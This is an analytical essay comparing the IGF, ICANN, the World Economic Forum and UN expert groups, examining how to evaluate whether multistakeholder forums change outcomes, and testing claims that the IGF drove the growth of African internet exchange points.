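# What multistakeholder forums have changed in technology governance

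## What is a multistakeholder forum, and how do these four differ?

A multistakeholder forum brings governments, companies, technical experts and civil society together to discuss a shared problem or set rules for it. Civil society means groups outside government and business, such as charities and campaigners. The older approach to cross-border problems is multilateral, meaning that governments negotiate with one another and only governments decide. Treaty conferences and the United Nations General Assembly work that way.

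Technology policy has used both methods, and four bodies show the range. The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) is a yearly UN meeting for discussion. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates the internet's naming system and contracts with the companies that run it and sell names. The World Economic Forum (WEF), best known for its January meeting in Davos, Switzerland, brings together companies and politicians and publishes guidance. In UN expert groups, states negotiate on subjects such as cyber operations.

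Multistakeholder arrangements differ in who makes the decisions as well as in who takes part. Scholte (2020) distinguishes two types in *Multistakeholderism*, a survey of the research. In the "ancillary" type, an intergovernmental organisation consults companies or campaigners, but states still make the decision. In the "executive" type, the mixed body makes and administers the rules itself and answers to no intergovernmental organisation. Scholte gives ICANN as an example of the executive type and places the IGF between the two, since it formally belongs to the UN but in practice largely runs itself.

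### How domain names work

A domain name, such as example.org, is a readable label that stands for a numerical address on the internet. The domain name system is the directory that translates the name into the address each time someone types a name or clicks a link.

The root zone, at the top of the directory, is a master list of every ending, such as .com, .org or .fr. A registry is the organisation that runs one of these endings and keeps the database of all the names under it. Verisign runs .com, and Public Interest Registry runs .org. A registrar is a company, such as GoDaddy, that sells names to the public and has the registry enter each sale in its database. Most people who buy a name deal only with a registrar.

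Some domain name endings belong to countries, such as .fr for France. Most of the others, including .com and .org, are called generic, and ICANN's contracts cover these. An ending that is missing from the root zone does not work for ordinary users, and a registrar that cannot write to a registry's database cannot sell names under that registry's ending. Somebody therefore has to decide which endings go in the root zone and who may write to the databases.

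### From ICANN to the Tunis Agenda

In the 1990s the US government, which had paid for much of the research behind the internet, oversaw its naming system. Administrations of both parties had wanted since 1997 to hand that system to the private sector, according to the *Fact Sheet* (2016) from NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that handled the matter. The handover went through ICANN, a non-profit corporation under Californian law, whose original bylaws ICANNWiki's *ICANN Bylaws* dates to 6 November 1998. The United States kept its oversight of the central records of names, addresses and protocol numbers until 2016.

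This left a private corporation in California, answerable to one government, in charge of something every country was coming to depend on. Several governments wanted an intergovernmental body to take over. The dispute became public at the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in December 2003 and in Tunis in November 2005. The Internet Governance Forum's account of its origins lists internet governance among the most controversial subjects at Geneva, where delegates had trouble even defining the term. They passed the question to a working group. According to a volume published by Tudor Rose, the group's tasks included writing a working definition and developing a common understanding of the "respective roles and responsibilities" of governments, international organisations, companies and civil society.

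Governments kept part of that phrase two years later in the World Summit on the Information Society's *Tunis Agenda for the Information Society* (2005). The agenda defines internet governance as governments, the private sector and civil society, "in their respective roles", developing and applying the shared principles, rules, decision-making procedures and programmes that shape how the internet evolves and how people use it.

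Under this definition, all three groups help make rules as well as apply them, but the phrase "in their respective roles" leaves open who does which. Campaigners can read the definition as a promise of equal standing. Governments can read it together with the next paragraph of the Agenda to mean that states make policy and everyone else contributes. That paragraph reserves policy authority over internet-related public issues to states as their "sovereign right", gives companies an important role in the technical and economic fields, and credits civil society with a role "especially at community level".

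The rest of the Tunis Agenda supports both the multilateral and the multistakeholder approach. Governments agreed that international management of the internet should be "multilateral", with the full involvement of other stakeholders, and that a multistakeholder approach should apply "as far as possible, at all levels". They described the new discussion forum they requested as both "multilateral" and "multi-stakeholder". Strictly speaking, no process can be both, and the wording looks like a compromise between the two camps. In practice, the incumbents did well. Governments recognised that existing arrangements had worked effectively with the private sector leading day-to-day operations, and called for "enhanced cooperation" among themselves on public policy, but not on routine technical matters. ICANN continued to operate, and the IGF was created alongside it.

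### The four bodies compared

The same five facts about each body show how different these instruments are.

| | IGF | ICANN | WEF | UN expert groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it | UN Secretary-General, at the request of the 2005 summit | Private founders acting on US policy, 1998 | Klaus Schwab, 1971 | The General Assembly, or the parties to a treaty |
| Who pays | Voluntary donors; the host country pays for the meeting | Registries and registrars, through fees | Mainly partner and member companies | UN member states, or the treaty's parties |
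| Who may take part | Anyone, free of charge | Anyone may join in policy work; governments advise | Partners, members and invited guests | Experts from 15 to 25 states, or all parties to the treaty |
| What it can decide | Nothing binding | Policies that bind companies under contract | Nothing binding; it publishes guidance | A report with recommendations, by consensus |
| What happens to a member who ignores it | Nothing | Breach of contract, and in the end loss of the right to sell names or run an ending | No penalty | No legal penalty; other states may object |

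### The IGF

At the World Summit on the Information Society in Tunis, governments gave the IGF a twelve-point mandate, mostly to discuss, facilitate, interface and advise. One point allows it to "make recommendations" where appropriate, but the summit also ruled out any oversight function, any part in the internet's technical operation and any binding result. The forum adopts no resolutions. Each meeting produces a summary by the chair and, since 2017, a set of short "Messages" with the main points. Afnic, the registry for .fr, describes the IGF as a place for discussion and informal understanding in which no single actor can claim pre-eminence.

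The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) first met in Athens in 2006. An advisory group of 40 people plans its programme. The UN Secretary-General appoints them from governments, companies, civil society and the academic and technical communities. A trust fund of voluntary contributions pays for a small secretariat in Geneva and some of the travel of members from developing countries, while the government hosting each annual meeting covers most of that meeting's costs. The UN General Assembly renewed the forum twice and made it permanent in December 2025, but its income is still voluntary. Since the IGF has participants but no members, a company or state that disregards everything it hears there has no membership to lose.

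### ICANN

ICANN's power comes from contracts. Its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) allow it to "negotiate, enter into and enforce agreements", but state that it holds no regulatory authority from any government. They also bar it from regulating the content that internet services carry and from acting as a registry or registrar in competition with the companies its policies affect. A company that wants to sell names under the generic endings needs ICANN's accreditation. Under the *2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (2013), this means that ICANN sets minimum standards for the work and signs up the companies that meet them. An organisation that wants to run a generic ending signs a registry agreement with ICANN. Undated ICANN slides give totals of 1,129 registry agreements and 2,809 accreditations.

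The same contracts fund ICANN, because they require registries and registrars to pay fees, which these companies recover from the people who buy names. ICANN can also end its agreement with a registrar that breaks the terms, and the company can then no longer register names under the generic endings. Governments have signed no such contract, so neither the fees nor the sanction applies to them.

ICANN reverses the Tunis formula's division of labour. The private sector leads the open processes that produce policy, and the bylaws use "private sector" unusually broadly, to include civil society, the technical community, academia and end users. Governments do not run the process, but they have their own committee, whose advice the board must "duly" take into account. If a policy would substantially affect the internet's operation or third parties, the board must publish the proposal at least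 21 days before voting, let people comment on it and on one another's comments, and ask for governments' opinion where public policy is at stake. After the vote, it must publish its reasons and how each director voted.

### The World Economic Forum

The WEF is a Swiss non-profit foundation, not a UN body or a standard-setter. Klaus Schwab built it from 1971 with his own money, according to those close to him. *The Davos set in decline*, a 2025 Financial Times article carried by Swissinfo, puts its annual revenue above half a billion dollars. Most of its income comes from membership, partnership and registration fees, and it also receives donations. Its *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) describes a network of 11 centres that bring people together, run multi-year initiatives and publish reports, and lists a record 973 partners. An older Swissinfo explainer reported that about 100 large multinationals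 supplied most of the funding and took part in decisions on the agenda. In the IGF, no group of paying companies has a comparable role.

Anyone can attend an IGF meeting, but Davos requires an invitation and, for companies, a fee. *Inside Davos' pricey power club* (Lake, 2026) reports company memberships from about $75,000 to $758,000 a year, plus a badge for each delegate that could cost up to $35,000 in 2025. The WEF counts as multistakeholder because heads of government, academics and activists also attend, though its organisers choose which of them come. Nearly 3,000 people from more than 130 countries attended in January 2026.

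Delivorias (2016), in *The World Economic Forum*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, reports that supporters see the WEF as a place where business, charities and politicians debate solutions, while critics see an opaque venue where leaders take decisions without answering to voters or shareholders. If the critics are right, the people who meet at Davos make those decisions, not the foundation, which has no power to bind anyone. WEF staff check whether partners and members are suitable, so the foundation can turn a company away, but partners have no obligation to read its reports.

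### UN expert groups

A Group of Governmental Experts is a small committee that the UN Secretary-General may appoint to study a question and report to the General Assembly, according to *United Nations Groups of Governmental Experts (GGE)* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on weapons risks. The groups on cyber security are the main example in technology. *Developments in the Field of Information and Telecommunications* (2019), a fact sheet from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists six of them from 2004 onward, growing from 15 members to 25. The Secretary-General considers geographical balance when choosing the countries, and the group that began work in 2019 included China, Russia and the United States. Digital Watch's *Advancing responsible state behaviour in cyberspace in the context of international security* (2018) records that the General Assembly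 considered the budget implications of that group before voting to create it. UN member states pay for the group through the UN budget.

Members officially sit "in their personal capacity", according to UNODA, but in practice governments use the groups to negotiate, partly because the UN's regular disarmament bodies have been deadlocked for years. The groups work by consensus, so one member can block a report, and the cyber groups of 2004–2005 and 2016–2017 both ended without agreement. Reports that are agreed are advisory. A 2018 UN General Assembly resolution on cyber security called the norms of state behaviour in this field "voluntary and non-binding".

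The UN's group on autonomous weapons has the same name, but its members are all the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Other states, civil society and academics may attend, according to UNODA, but the parties make the decisions. In 2018 the General Assembly also set up a working group on cyber security that was open to every member state, and provided for one consultative meeting with industry, civil society and academia.

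Under the definition at the start of this section, the expert groups are multilateral, with outsiders playing at most a small, secondary role. They still belong beside the other three because cyber attacks and autonomous weapons are largely a matter of what states do, and states have kept the negotiation of those rules to themselves. Including them also helps because, if every forum compared here had companies and campaigners as participants, nobody could tell whether a result came from the mix of participants or from something else, such as ICANN's contracts. When the UN turned to artificial intelligence in 2025, it drew on both traditions, creating a panel of scientists and a yearly dialogue open to governments and others.

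## How can we tell whether a forum changed an outcome?

A forum has changed an outcome if governments or firms act differently because it exists, and the problem it addresses changes as a result. Forums usually publish things that are easier to count, such as attendance, documents or the number of companies that have signed up. Four steps lead from a meeting to a change in the world. The forum produces a text or a body (output). A government or firm formally adopts it by signing it, passing a law or writing it into a contract (uptake). Governments or firms then act differently (behaviour). Finally, the risk or benefit the forum addresses changes (effect).

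Oil tankers show that one step can happen without the next. After unloading, a tanker takes on sea water as ballast, and water carried in the cargo tanks is mixed with oil when it is discharged. Governments had agreed limits on such discharges in the 1950s, so there was output and uptake. Yet from 1954 to 1978 tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount, according to Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996). In 1978 governments instead used the MARPOL treaty to require tankers to carry separate ballast tanks. Nearly all owners complied, so behaviour changed. The effect would be the reduction in oil reaching the sea, which a count of ballast tanks does not measure.

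The four steps come from research on international regimes, the sets of rules and institutions through which states manage a shared problem. This research separates outputs, outcomes and impacts. Brockmyer and Fox (2015) adapted their version from the political scientist Oran Young for *Assessing the Evidence*, a review of five open government initiatives. They call the middle stage "effectiveness", meaning how far an initiative has helped to change policy or public debate, and reserve "impact" for measurable social, economic or environmental change. The four steps divide the middle stage into uptake and behaviour because a government can sign a text and then carry on as before.

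Outside causes matter more at each step from outputs to impacts. Brockmyer and Fox note that an initiative largely controls its own outputs, while impacts depend mostly on things beyond its control. A well-run forum can therefore fail to achieve its intended impact, and a problem can shrink without the forum's help. For example, a fall in cyber attacks after a UN report would be weak evidence that the report had helped, unless some state had also changed its conduct because of it.

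### What would have happened without the forum

The counterfactual is what would have happened without the forum. Lawyers and economists apply the same test when they ask whether a result would have occurred "but for" a particular cause. Brockmyer and Fox give an example from the Extractive Industries Transparency Initiative (EITI), under which governments and companies disclose what oil, gas and mining firms pay the state. Nigeria compared the two sets of records, as EITI requires, and found billions of dollars in missing tax payments. Brockmyer and Fox conclude that Nigeria would not have recovered any of the money without EITI. The case is strong because only a few steps led from EITI to the recovery and each left a record, but it assumes that no Nigerian government would have ordered the same comparison without EITI.

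Nobody can observe the counterfactual, so evaluators have to estimate it. Four kinds of evidence help.

Timing is the easiest thing to check. If conduct changed before the forum acted, the forum could only have influenced it in some other way, such as by leading people to expect a rule. If conduct changed afterwards, other events of the same period may explain it. For example, CoST, an initiative on openness in public construction, made little headway in Malawi until a corruption scandal known as Cashgate drew attention to building contracts. CoST may still have mattered, because it had a disclosure procedure ready when officials wanted one.

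Comparing participants with non-participants comes closer to showing what would have happened without the forum, and one study of attendance at Davos does this. The method works only where similar outsiders exist. ICANN's contracts cover all registrars of generic names, for example, so the nearest outsiders are the companies and registries that handle only country-code domains. Statistical studies of EITI have compared member countries with others. Brockmyer and Fox report that membership was correlated with some economic indicators, such as foreign investment, but not with perceptions of corruption, and that the studies could not establish what caused the correlations. Most of these studies also treated all members alike, although some do far more than others.

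Documents can show that a government or company used a forum's work. MSI Integrity's *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), a study of 40 initiatives that set standards for companies or governments, found that at least 16 of 23 national plans on business and human rights referred to such initiatives. A reference shows that officials knew of an initiative, but they may have cited it to support a decision they had already made. A draft that changed after a forum's meeting, or a law that copies an unusual phrase from its documents, is better evidence that the forum had influence.

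Participants' testimony can supply reasons that documents leave out, and it is most useful when it names a mechanism that others can check. In Malawi, a CoST board member told Brockmyer and Fox that the agencies buying construction work had at first chosen which projects outsiders could review. The national construction council then found a regulatory loophole that let it choose the projects, and the agencies had to submit them. An evaluator can look up the regulation and the projects. A participant's statement that a forum built trust is much harder to test, even if it is true.

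### The selection effect

Members of a forum may keep their promises because they only promised what they already meant to do. Downs and colleagues made this argument about treaties, against what they call the "managerial" school of international relations. Its leading figures, Abram and Antonia Chayes, had observed that states mostly comply with their agreements and that punishment has little to do with it. They and others inferred that future cooperation should rely on consultation, technical help and openness, with little enforcement.

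Downs and colleagues agree that states usually comply with treaties, but they argue that compliance alone is weak evidence of a treaty's effect. They imagine a school board member checking whether cuts to rehearsals have harmed the district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts at home and fifteen in a district that made no cuts, hears few wrong notes in either, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. But the orchestras that lost their rehearsals may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

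To correct for this, Downs and colleagues look at a treaty's "depth", meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. They estimate what states would have done from conditions at the time of signing or from the trend beforehand. A simple model then links depth to enforcement. Two countries each charge a 100% tariff on the other's goods. Both gain if both cut their tariffs, but each gains more by cheating while the other complies. The only deterrent is that the other country will raise its own tariff again for some number of periods. As the agreed cut deepens, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. With a 5% interest rate, the threat of two periods of punishment is enough to sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent punishment cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. Countries that cannot punish one another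 will therefore sign shallow treaties and have excellent records of complying with them.

Some arms control agreements required little change from the states that signed them. The first strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, in 1972, froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and let the Soviet Union finish those under construction. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50 to 70%. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that damage the ozone layer is a more surprising example, since many people regard it as a triumph. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the cuts in emissions came before states ratified it, and cite economists who concluded that it formalized cuts polluters were already prepared to make. The timing alone doesn't show that the protocol had no effect,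 because firms that expect a rule may act before it binds them.

We can make the same error about voluntary forums in a second way. Members choose the terms of a pledge, as states choose the terms of a treaty, but companies also choose whether to join. If the most careful companies join, the members will look better than the rest of the industry even if the forum has no effect.

### Replies to the argument

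Members of the managerial school attribute most violations of international agreements to vague texts, governments too weak to carry out what they signed, and economic or social changes that nobody controls, rather than to cheating. They also argue that punishment burdens the states that impose it and works mainly when powerful states use it against weak ones. If they are right, a forum that clarifies rules and trains officials can change conduct without sanctions.

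Both sides cite the oil tanker treaty. Ronald Mitchell, who belongs to the managerial school, studied the treaty, which made violations easier to see. Downs and colleagues reply that it also let ports detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Because the two changes came together, we cannot tell from this case how much each contributed.

Some deep agreements have also worked with little provision for punishment. The START treaty on long-range nuclear weapons cut warheads by about 40%. Downs and colleagues concede that such agreements exist, but doubt that START is as deep as it looks, because the Soviet political system behind the earlier build-up no longer existed. They also concede that changes in technology, prices and ideas have produced more international cooperation than dispute settlement and enforcement combined. This matters for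 a body like the IGF, which can offer little except ideas. If years of discussion there made a government willing to sign an agreement, the forum is partly responsible for that willingness, and an evaluator who looks only at what happened after the signing will miss its effect.

Shallow agreements can also be valuable. When nobody gains by breaking a rule, as with a shared technical standard, the rule needs no enforcement, and high compliance achieves its purpose. Selection can also hide a real effect. EITI and the other open-government initiatives admit countries with poor records to help them improve, so members may start out worse than the non-members they are compared with. The argument by Downs and colleagues therefore does not show that forums without sanctions achieve nothing, but it does mean that a compliance rate is uninformative until someone has estimated how far the promise departed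 from the existing trend.

### An invented example

Suppose a forum publishes guidance asking software companies to name a contact for people who find security flaws. Two years later, it announces that 24 of its 30 members, or 80%, have done so. An analyst then finds 40 similar companies that never joined, and 28 of them, or 70%, also name a contact. At that rate, 21 of the 30 members would have named a contact without the forum. On this comparison, the forum can claim credit for three of the 24 adoptions.

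The analyst then learns that when the forum began, 18 members (60%) and 20 non-members (50%) already named a contact. Adoption rose by 20 percentage points in both groups.

| What the analyst compares | Calculation | Adoptions credited to the forum |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; every adopter counts | 24 of 30 members | 24 |
| Members with non-members after two years | 80% − 70% = 10 points, or 10% of 30 | 3 |
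| The rise among members with the rise among non-members | 20 points − 20 points | 0 |

The last figure is also an estimate. Of the companies that had not adopted the practice at the start, six of 12 members and eight of 20 non-members did so later. If the forum caused the difference between 50% and 40%, it accounts for about one adoption. With groups this small, chance could shift the 10-point gap in the second row by about 20 points either way. Some non-members may also have read the guidance, in which case the comparison understates the forum's influence. But if a recent break-in had alarmed the companies that joined, even one adoption may be too high an estimate.

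### Results outside technology

Few evaluations of real initiatives use a comparison group. The largest set of cases comes from the 2002 World Summit on Sustainable Development in Johannesburg, which encouraged governments, companies and charities to form voluntary partnerships and register them with the UN. *Transnational multistakeholder partnerships for sustainable development* (Pattberg and Widerberg, 2015) reports on 340 of them more than five years after they began. About 38% had produced little or no measurable output. Of the partnerships that had produced something, about 42% were doing things not directly related to their stated goals. Altogether, 211 of the 340 were inactive, had no output or were doing something other than what they had announced.

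These partnerships did not produce output that matched their aims, so we can judge them without a counterfactual, although a partnership that did useful work without publishing anything would also count as a failure. Many had few resources. About 30% seemed to have staff, and 15% gave a budget plan. The remaining 129 produced output that matched their aims, but that does not show that anyone's conduct changed. Pattberg and Widerberg do name individual successes, including GAVI, which expands access to vaccines, and the Forest Stewardship Council, which sets standards for forestry. Good and bad cases are most useful when compared. Szulecki, Pattberg and Biermann did this for the 46 energy partnerships in the same database. Their paper, *Explaining variation in the effectiveness of transnational energy partnerships*, compares five that seemed the most effective with five weaker ones.

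Brockmyer and Fox examined whether EITI, CoST, the Open Government Partnership and two newer initiatives on public budgets and contracts had made governments more open and accountable, and whether they had wider social or economic effects. They collected 338 documents, set aside single-country studies for lack of time, and based their findings on 79 of the rest and on 27 interviews. In at least some countries, EITI, CoST and the Open Government Partnership had led governments to publish more information. There was little evidence that this had made governments more accountable, and evidence of wider social or economic impact was weak or non-existent. In the Transparency and Accountability Initiative's *From Transparency to Accountability?*, Fox suggests that publishing information may not lead to accountability because the officials who publish data often have no power over those who could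 act on it, and because campaigners struggle to turn technical figures into something the public can use.

Four of the five initiatives were young in 2015, so they may have lacked evidence of impact because it was too early. MSI Integrity's study, five years later, makes that explanation less convincing. The 40 initiatives it examined set standards for industries such as palm oil, clothing and mining, and more than 10,000 companies took part in them. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest had directly measured their effects on the workers and communities they were meant to protect. Many presented growth, such as the number of factories audited, as if it were impact. Basic facts about uptake and behaviour were also often missing. For example, seven of the 18 initiatives with the power to discipline members did not list those they had suspended or expelled.

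MSI Integrity concluded that the initiatives had failed to protect human rights, though they could be good places for learning and building trust. Its evidence supports the criticism of weak monitoring better than it supports a finding of no effect. Forced labour persisted in industries that the initiatives covered, but with no comparison, nobody knows whether it would have been worse without them. In agriculture and food, too, organisers, members and funders rarely know how well their platforms work, according to *Are multi-stakeholder platforms effective approaches to agri-food sustainability?* (Thorpe, Sprenger and colleagues, 2022).

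Scholte's survey of more than 300 writings helps explain why the evidence is still thin. Most research examines one initiative or one policy field. Scholte found few systematic comparisons across fields and a shortage of large datasets and surveys, and called for more work on the effects of multistakeholder bodies. Case studies can trace a mechanism in detail, but each defines success in its own way, so their results can't be combined into a success rate. Hofmann (2020), in *The Multistakeholder Concept as Narrative*, writes that most case studies report disappointing results. This claim rests partly on another publication by Pattberg and Widerberg about the same kind of partnership, so it should not count as wholly separate confirmation.

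### Who writes the evaluations

Most evaluations come from people who take part in these initiatives or pay for them. The Transparency and Accountability Initiative, which commissioned the review by Brockmyer and Fox, is a group of five donors, four of which supported at least two of the initiatives under review. Fox also sat on an expert panel of the Open Government Partnership. Of the 27 people interviewed for the review, 15 were staff or board members of the initiatives and one was an outside researcher. The interviewees agreed that changes of government had set the work back, but most would not say in which countries. 3ie, an organisation that promotes impact evaluation, gives the review a "low" confidence rating in an evidence map. One of the main studies of the IGF was also commissioned.

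Critics have interests too. MSI Integrity had taken money from two of the same five donors, and by the time it declared the initiatives a failure, it was moving on to promote companies owned and run by workers and communities. Hofmann has long taken part in internet governance meetings and uses that experience as evidence.

These studies are still useful, but some of their findings deserve more trust than others. A finding that is awkward for a study's funders is more credible than one that flatters them. Brockmyer and Fox's finding that evidence of impact is weak is therefore more persuasive than their account of what makes initiatives succeed, which rests largely on what insiders believe. When a forum reports its own success, readers can ask whether the measure was chosen before the results were known and which of the four steps it covers, since membership totals, for example, measure uptake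 at most.

An evaluator who interviews only current members will also miss the groups that have left. Several campaign groups have quit initiatives because they saw too little action for the time and money they put in, according to MSI Integrity. Hofmann, drawing on other scholars, also describes strong pressure on organisations to take part in multistakeholder processes, which leaves less room for independent criticism of the results.

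## What has the Internet Governance Forum changed?

The IGF takes no binding decisions, so any change it has caused came from attendees acting differently after they went home. Two reports published before the UN's 2025 review of the forum try to trace such changes. Both conclude that the IGF has had real results and give the spread of internet exchange points in Africa as an example.

*Net Effects* (Caeiro, Zsiboracs and colleagues, 2024) is the more thorough study. The British government commissioned it from the DNS Research Federation, a non-profit. It draws on interviews with 48 people with long experience of the IGF, 58% of them from the Global South, and on a software analysis of themes in more than 1,500 IGF documents, about 12 million words. It classes an impact as direct where it found strong evidence that the forum influenced a particular outcome, and as indirect where other forces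 probably mattered too. It classes the forum's impact on exchange points and community networks as direct.

This design can show what people at the IGF talked about and what they believe came of it. It provides weaker evidence of what would have happened without the IGF, because Caeiro and colleagues had no comparison group and interviewed no one from outside the forum's circle. When asked whether they supported renewing the IGF, 93% of interviewees gave a score of four or five out of five, and 70% did so when asked whether it had produced relevant policy impact for their own region or group.

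In 2025, ICANN and the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes internet access and open standards, published a shorter document, *Footprints of 20 Years of the Internet Governance Forum*. For each of twelve topics, it describes a problem, lists IGF sessions about it and reports how things stand now. The two organisations concede that the forum's impact is "difficult to trace", because others carry out the solutions. Both wanted the UN to keep the existing model, and said so in the press release, ICANN's *What Holds the Internet Together and Why It's Now at Risk* (2025). Organisations of this kind are also among the IGF's largest sponsors, according to heise online's *Missing Link*.

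Listing IGF sessions alongside a trend can wrongly suggest that the sessions caused it. One of the twelve topics is DNSSEC, a system of digital signatures that lets computers detect forged answers from the domain name system. ICANN and the Internet Society report IGF sessions on DNSSEC and state that 93% of top-level domains now use it. Only 66% of country-code domains do, so nearly all generic domains must use it for the overall figure to reach 93%. ICANN's contracts cover the generic domains, which suggests that the contracts did more than the sessions to increase adoption.

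### What an exchange point does

The internet consists of separate networks that have to connect somewhere. If two providers in the same city have no direct link, each must pay a larger carrier to take its traffic, and an email between neighbours may travel to Europe and back. An internet exchange point is a shared facility where providers connect their equipment and exchange traffic directly.

Kenya's internet providers once had to send even local traffic through the national telephone company, which charged them the international rate. After they set up an internet exchange in Nairobi, the delay on local traffic fell from 200–600 milliseconds to 2–10, and providers saved nearly $1.5 million a year, according to ICANN and the Internet Society.

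The difficulty is mostly political. Competitors have to trust whoever runs the exchange, and a telephone monopoly has reason to object to it. A presentation from AfNOG (2006), a group of African network operators, put the technical work at 10% of the job and relationships at the other 90%. If that is right, a forum that gets competitors and regulators talking could plausibly help.

### The claim about African exchange points

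Caeiro and colleagues call the IGF a "key driver" of the growth in African internet exchange points, from 12 functioning exchanges in 2007 to 19 in 2010, 46 a decade later and 53 in 2023. In their account, global meetings first spread the idea that poorer countries needed exchanges, then examined what was stopping those countries from setting them up. From 2012, African regional meetings discussed how to pay for exchanges. National meetings brought competing providers together with regulators, and countries then changed or clarified their rules, for instance on whether an exchange needed a licence.

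Each stage is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. The account gives no example of an African country or law where the rules changed. Both supporting interview quotations come from one member of the African technical community, who had sat on the IGF's panels about exchanges. The most specific claim, from the record of a 2018 session, is that discussion at Bosnia's national IGF led to the country's exchange.

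The starting figure also makes the growth look larger than it was. The figure of 12 comes from the same interviewee, who counted only "functioning, responsive" exchanges. A survey described in the Internet Society's *Interconnection and Traffic exchange towards 80% locally accessed Internet traffic in Africa* (2017) found 17 exchanges in 2008, of which 12 were operationally responsive. The Internet Society's *Report from the IGF Rio Best Practices Session*, on a session at the 2007 forum, also gives 17. Growth to 2023 averaged 9.7% a year if the starting figure is 12, but 7.4% if it is 17. With 17 as the starting figure, the total tripled, rather than rising fivefold as Caeiro and colleagues report.

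### Before the IGF

Africa already had a movement to build internet exchange points when the forum first met in late 2006. In *State of IXPs/ISPAs and RXP in Africa*, an undated post from about 2006, AfrISPA, an association of African internet providers, counted six exchanges in 2002 and 15 at the time of writing. It credited support from CATIA, a programme led by the British aid ministry. Levin (2005) made the case for national exchanges in *Création de points d'échange Internet nationaux en Afrique*, a talk in Johannesburg, as head of a task force that CATIA and AfrISPA ran.

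According to AfNOG's presentation, at least eight exchanges opened between 2002 and 2005, including those in Mozambique, Egypt, Rwanda and Ghana. A list by oAfrica, a website on African internet use, adds Uganda and Tanzania. Kenya's providers opened theirs in November 2000. The government closed it two weeks later for infringing the telephone company's monopoly, and let it reopen in February 2002 after talks with the regulator. The best-documented savings in the case for the IGF therefore come from Kenya's exchange, which first opened six years before the forum existed.

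The table below gives the counts of African internet exchange points. Caeiro and colleagues date the figure of 19 to 2010, but ITWeb Africa's *It's boom time for Africa's internet exchange points development*, reporting on an Internet Society study, dates it to 2012. The latest figure comes from the head of the African exchange association, whom Luciani and Souter consulted for *Peering market at a glance* (2026), their review of exchanges worldwide.

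| Year | Exchanges in Africa | Average yearly growth since the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 6 | |
| about 2006 | 15 | 26% |
| 2007 | 17 | 13% |
| 2012 | 19 | 2% |
| 2015 | 34 | 21% |
| 2020 | 46 | 6% |
| 2023 | 53 | 5% |
| February 2026 | 58 | 3–4% |

The number of exchanges added each year is a fairer comparison than percentage growth, which looks high in the early years because there were so few exchanges. Africa gained nine between 2002 and 2006, or 2.25 a year, and 36 between 2007 and 2023, which is also 2.25 a year. The match is partly luck, since different people made the counts and AfrISPA's post has no exact date. Still, there is no sign in these counts that exchanges were added faster after the IGF began. AfrISPA had expected ten more by the end of 2006, but Africa took several more years to add them.

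The timing within the later period also weakens the case for IGF influence. The interviewee recalled speaking on IGF panels about exchanges between 2007 and 2012 and said the panels had a major effect in Africa, but the total rose only from 17 to 19 over those years. Even if the count of 19 dates from 2010, growth was only about 4% a year. Discussion may take years to have an effect, so this does not rule out an influence, but the rapid growth came between 2012 and 2015, when another cause was at work.

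### Growth in other regions

If the IGF had been a main cause of Africa's growth in internet exchange points, Africa might be expected to have outpaced regions where the forum's supporters credit it with less. The 2007 session report includes counts for every region from Packet Clearing House, a non-profit that helps set up exchanges. *Four New IXPs Take off in Central America and the Caribbean* (Rosas, 2021) gives counts for January 2021 from a global database.

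| Region | November 2007 | January 2021 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 17 | 39 | 2.3 |
| Asia-Pacific | 67 | 140 | 2.1 |
| Europe | 107 | 229 | 2.1 |
| Latin America and Caribbean | 20 | 96 | 4.8 |
| North America | 87 | 126 | 1.4 |
| World | 298 | 630 | 2.1 |

If Africa had grown at the combined rate of the other four regions, it would have had about 36 exchanges in 2021. By this count, it had 39. Other counts are more favorable to Africa. The 46 exchanges that the Internet Society reported for 2020 would put its ratio at 2.7, while part of Europe's rise came from better reporting, according to Euro-IX's *Internet Exchange Points 2020 Report* (2020). Because people from every region attend the IGF, the comparison can show whether Africa gained something extra but not whether the forum sped up growth everywhere.

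Latin America stands out for its growth in internet exchanges. *Survey on IXPS in Latin America and the Caribbean, 2021* (2022), by the regional exchange association LAC-IX, lists 98 working sites, of which 24 had started by 2010 and 89 by 2020. The survey leaves out sites that have closed, which exaggerates the growth. More than a third of the sites are in Brazil, where the cause is fairly clear. By 2007 the Brazilian Internet Steering Committee, which has members from government, business and civil society, had started a programme to build exchanges in cities across the country. Luciani and Souter think the result would have been virtually impossible without the money and organisation of NIC.br, which runs the .br domain. A multistakeholder body did help to build exchanges in Brazil, but it was a national one that could fund and run them.

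### The African Union's programme

Around 2012, a large aid programme began helping African countries set up internet exchanges. The African Union, the continent's intergovernmental organisation, ran the programme, called the African Internet Exchange System (AXIS), with €5.1 million from the EU-Africa Infrastructure Trust Fund and the government of Luxembourg. The African Union hired the Internet Society to train people in 30 countries, and the first workshop took place in Burkina Faso in September 2012.

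LuxDev's *African Internet Exchange System/ EU-Africa Infrastructure Trust Fund* (2017), an outside evaluation for Luxembourg's development agency, credits AXIS with 14 national exchanges by February 2017. That is roughly half of the 27 exchanges Africa gained between 2012 and 2020. The evaluators describe the World Bank's payment for equipment as key. AfNOG had reported in 2006 that exchanges were under way in Burundi and Benin. Burundi got one with AXIS's help in 2014 or later, and Benin's opened after an AXIS workshop.

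The dates make it hard to accept Caeiro and colleagues' account that the Luxembourg and EU money followed from the IGF process. The funders formally approved the grant in August 2010, two years before regional IGFs, by the same account, took up the question of funding. The forum might still have influenced the funders earlier, or helped local providers use the money, but the report documents neither.

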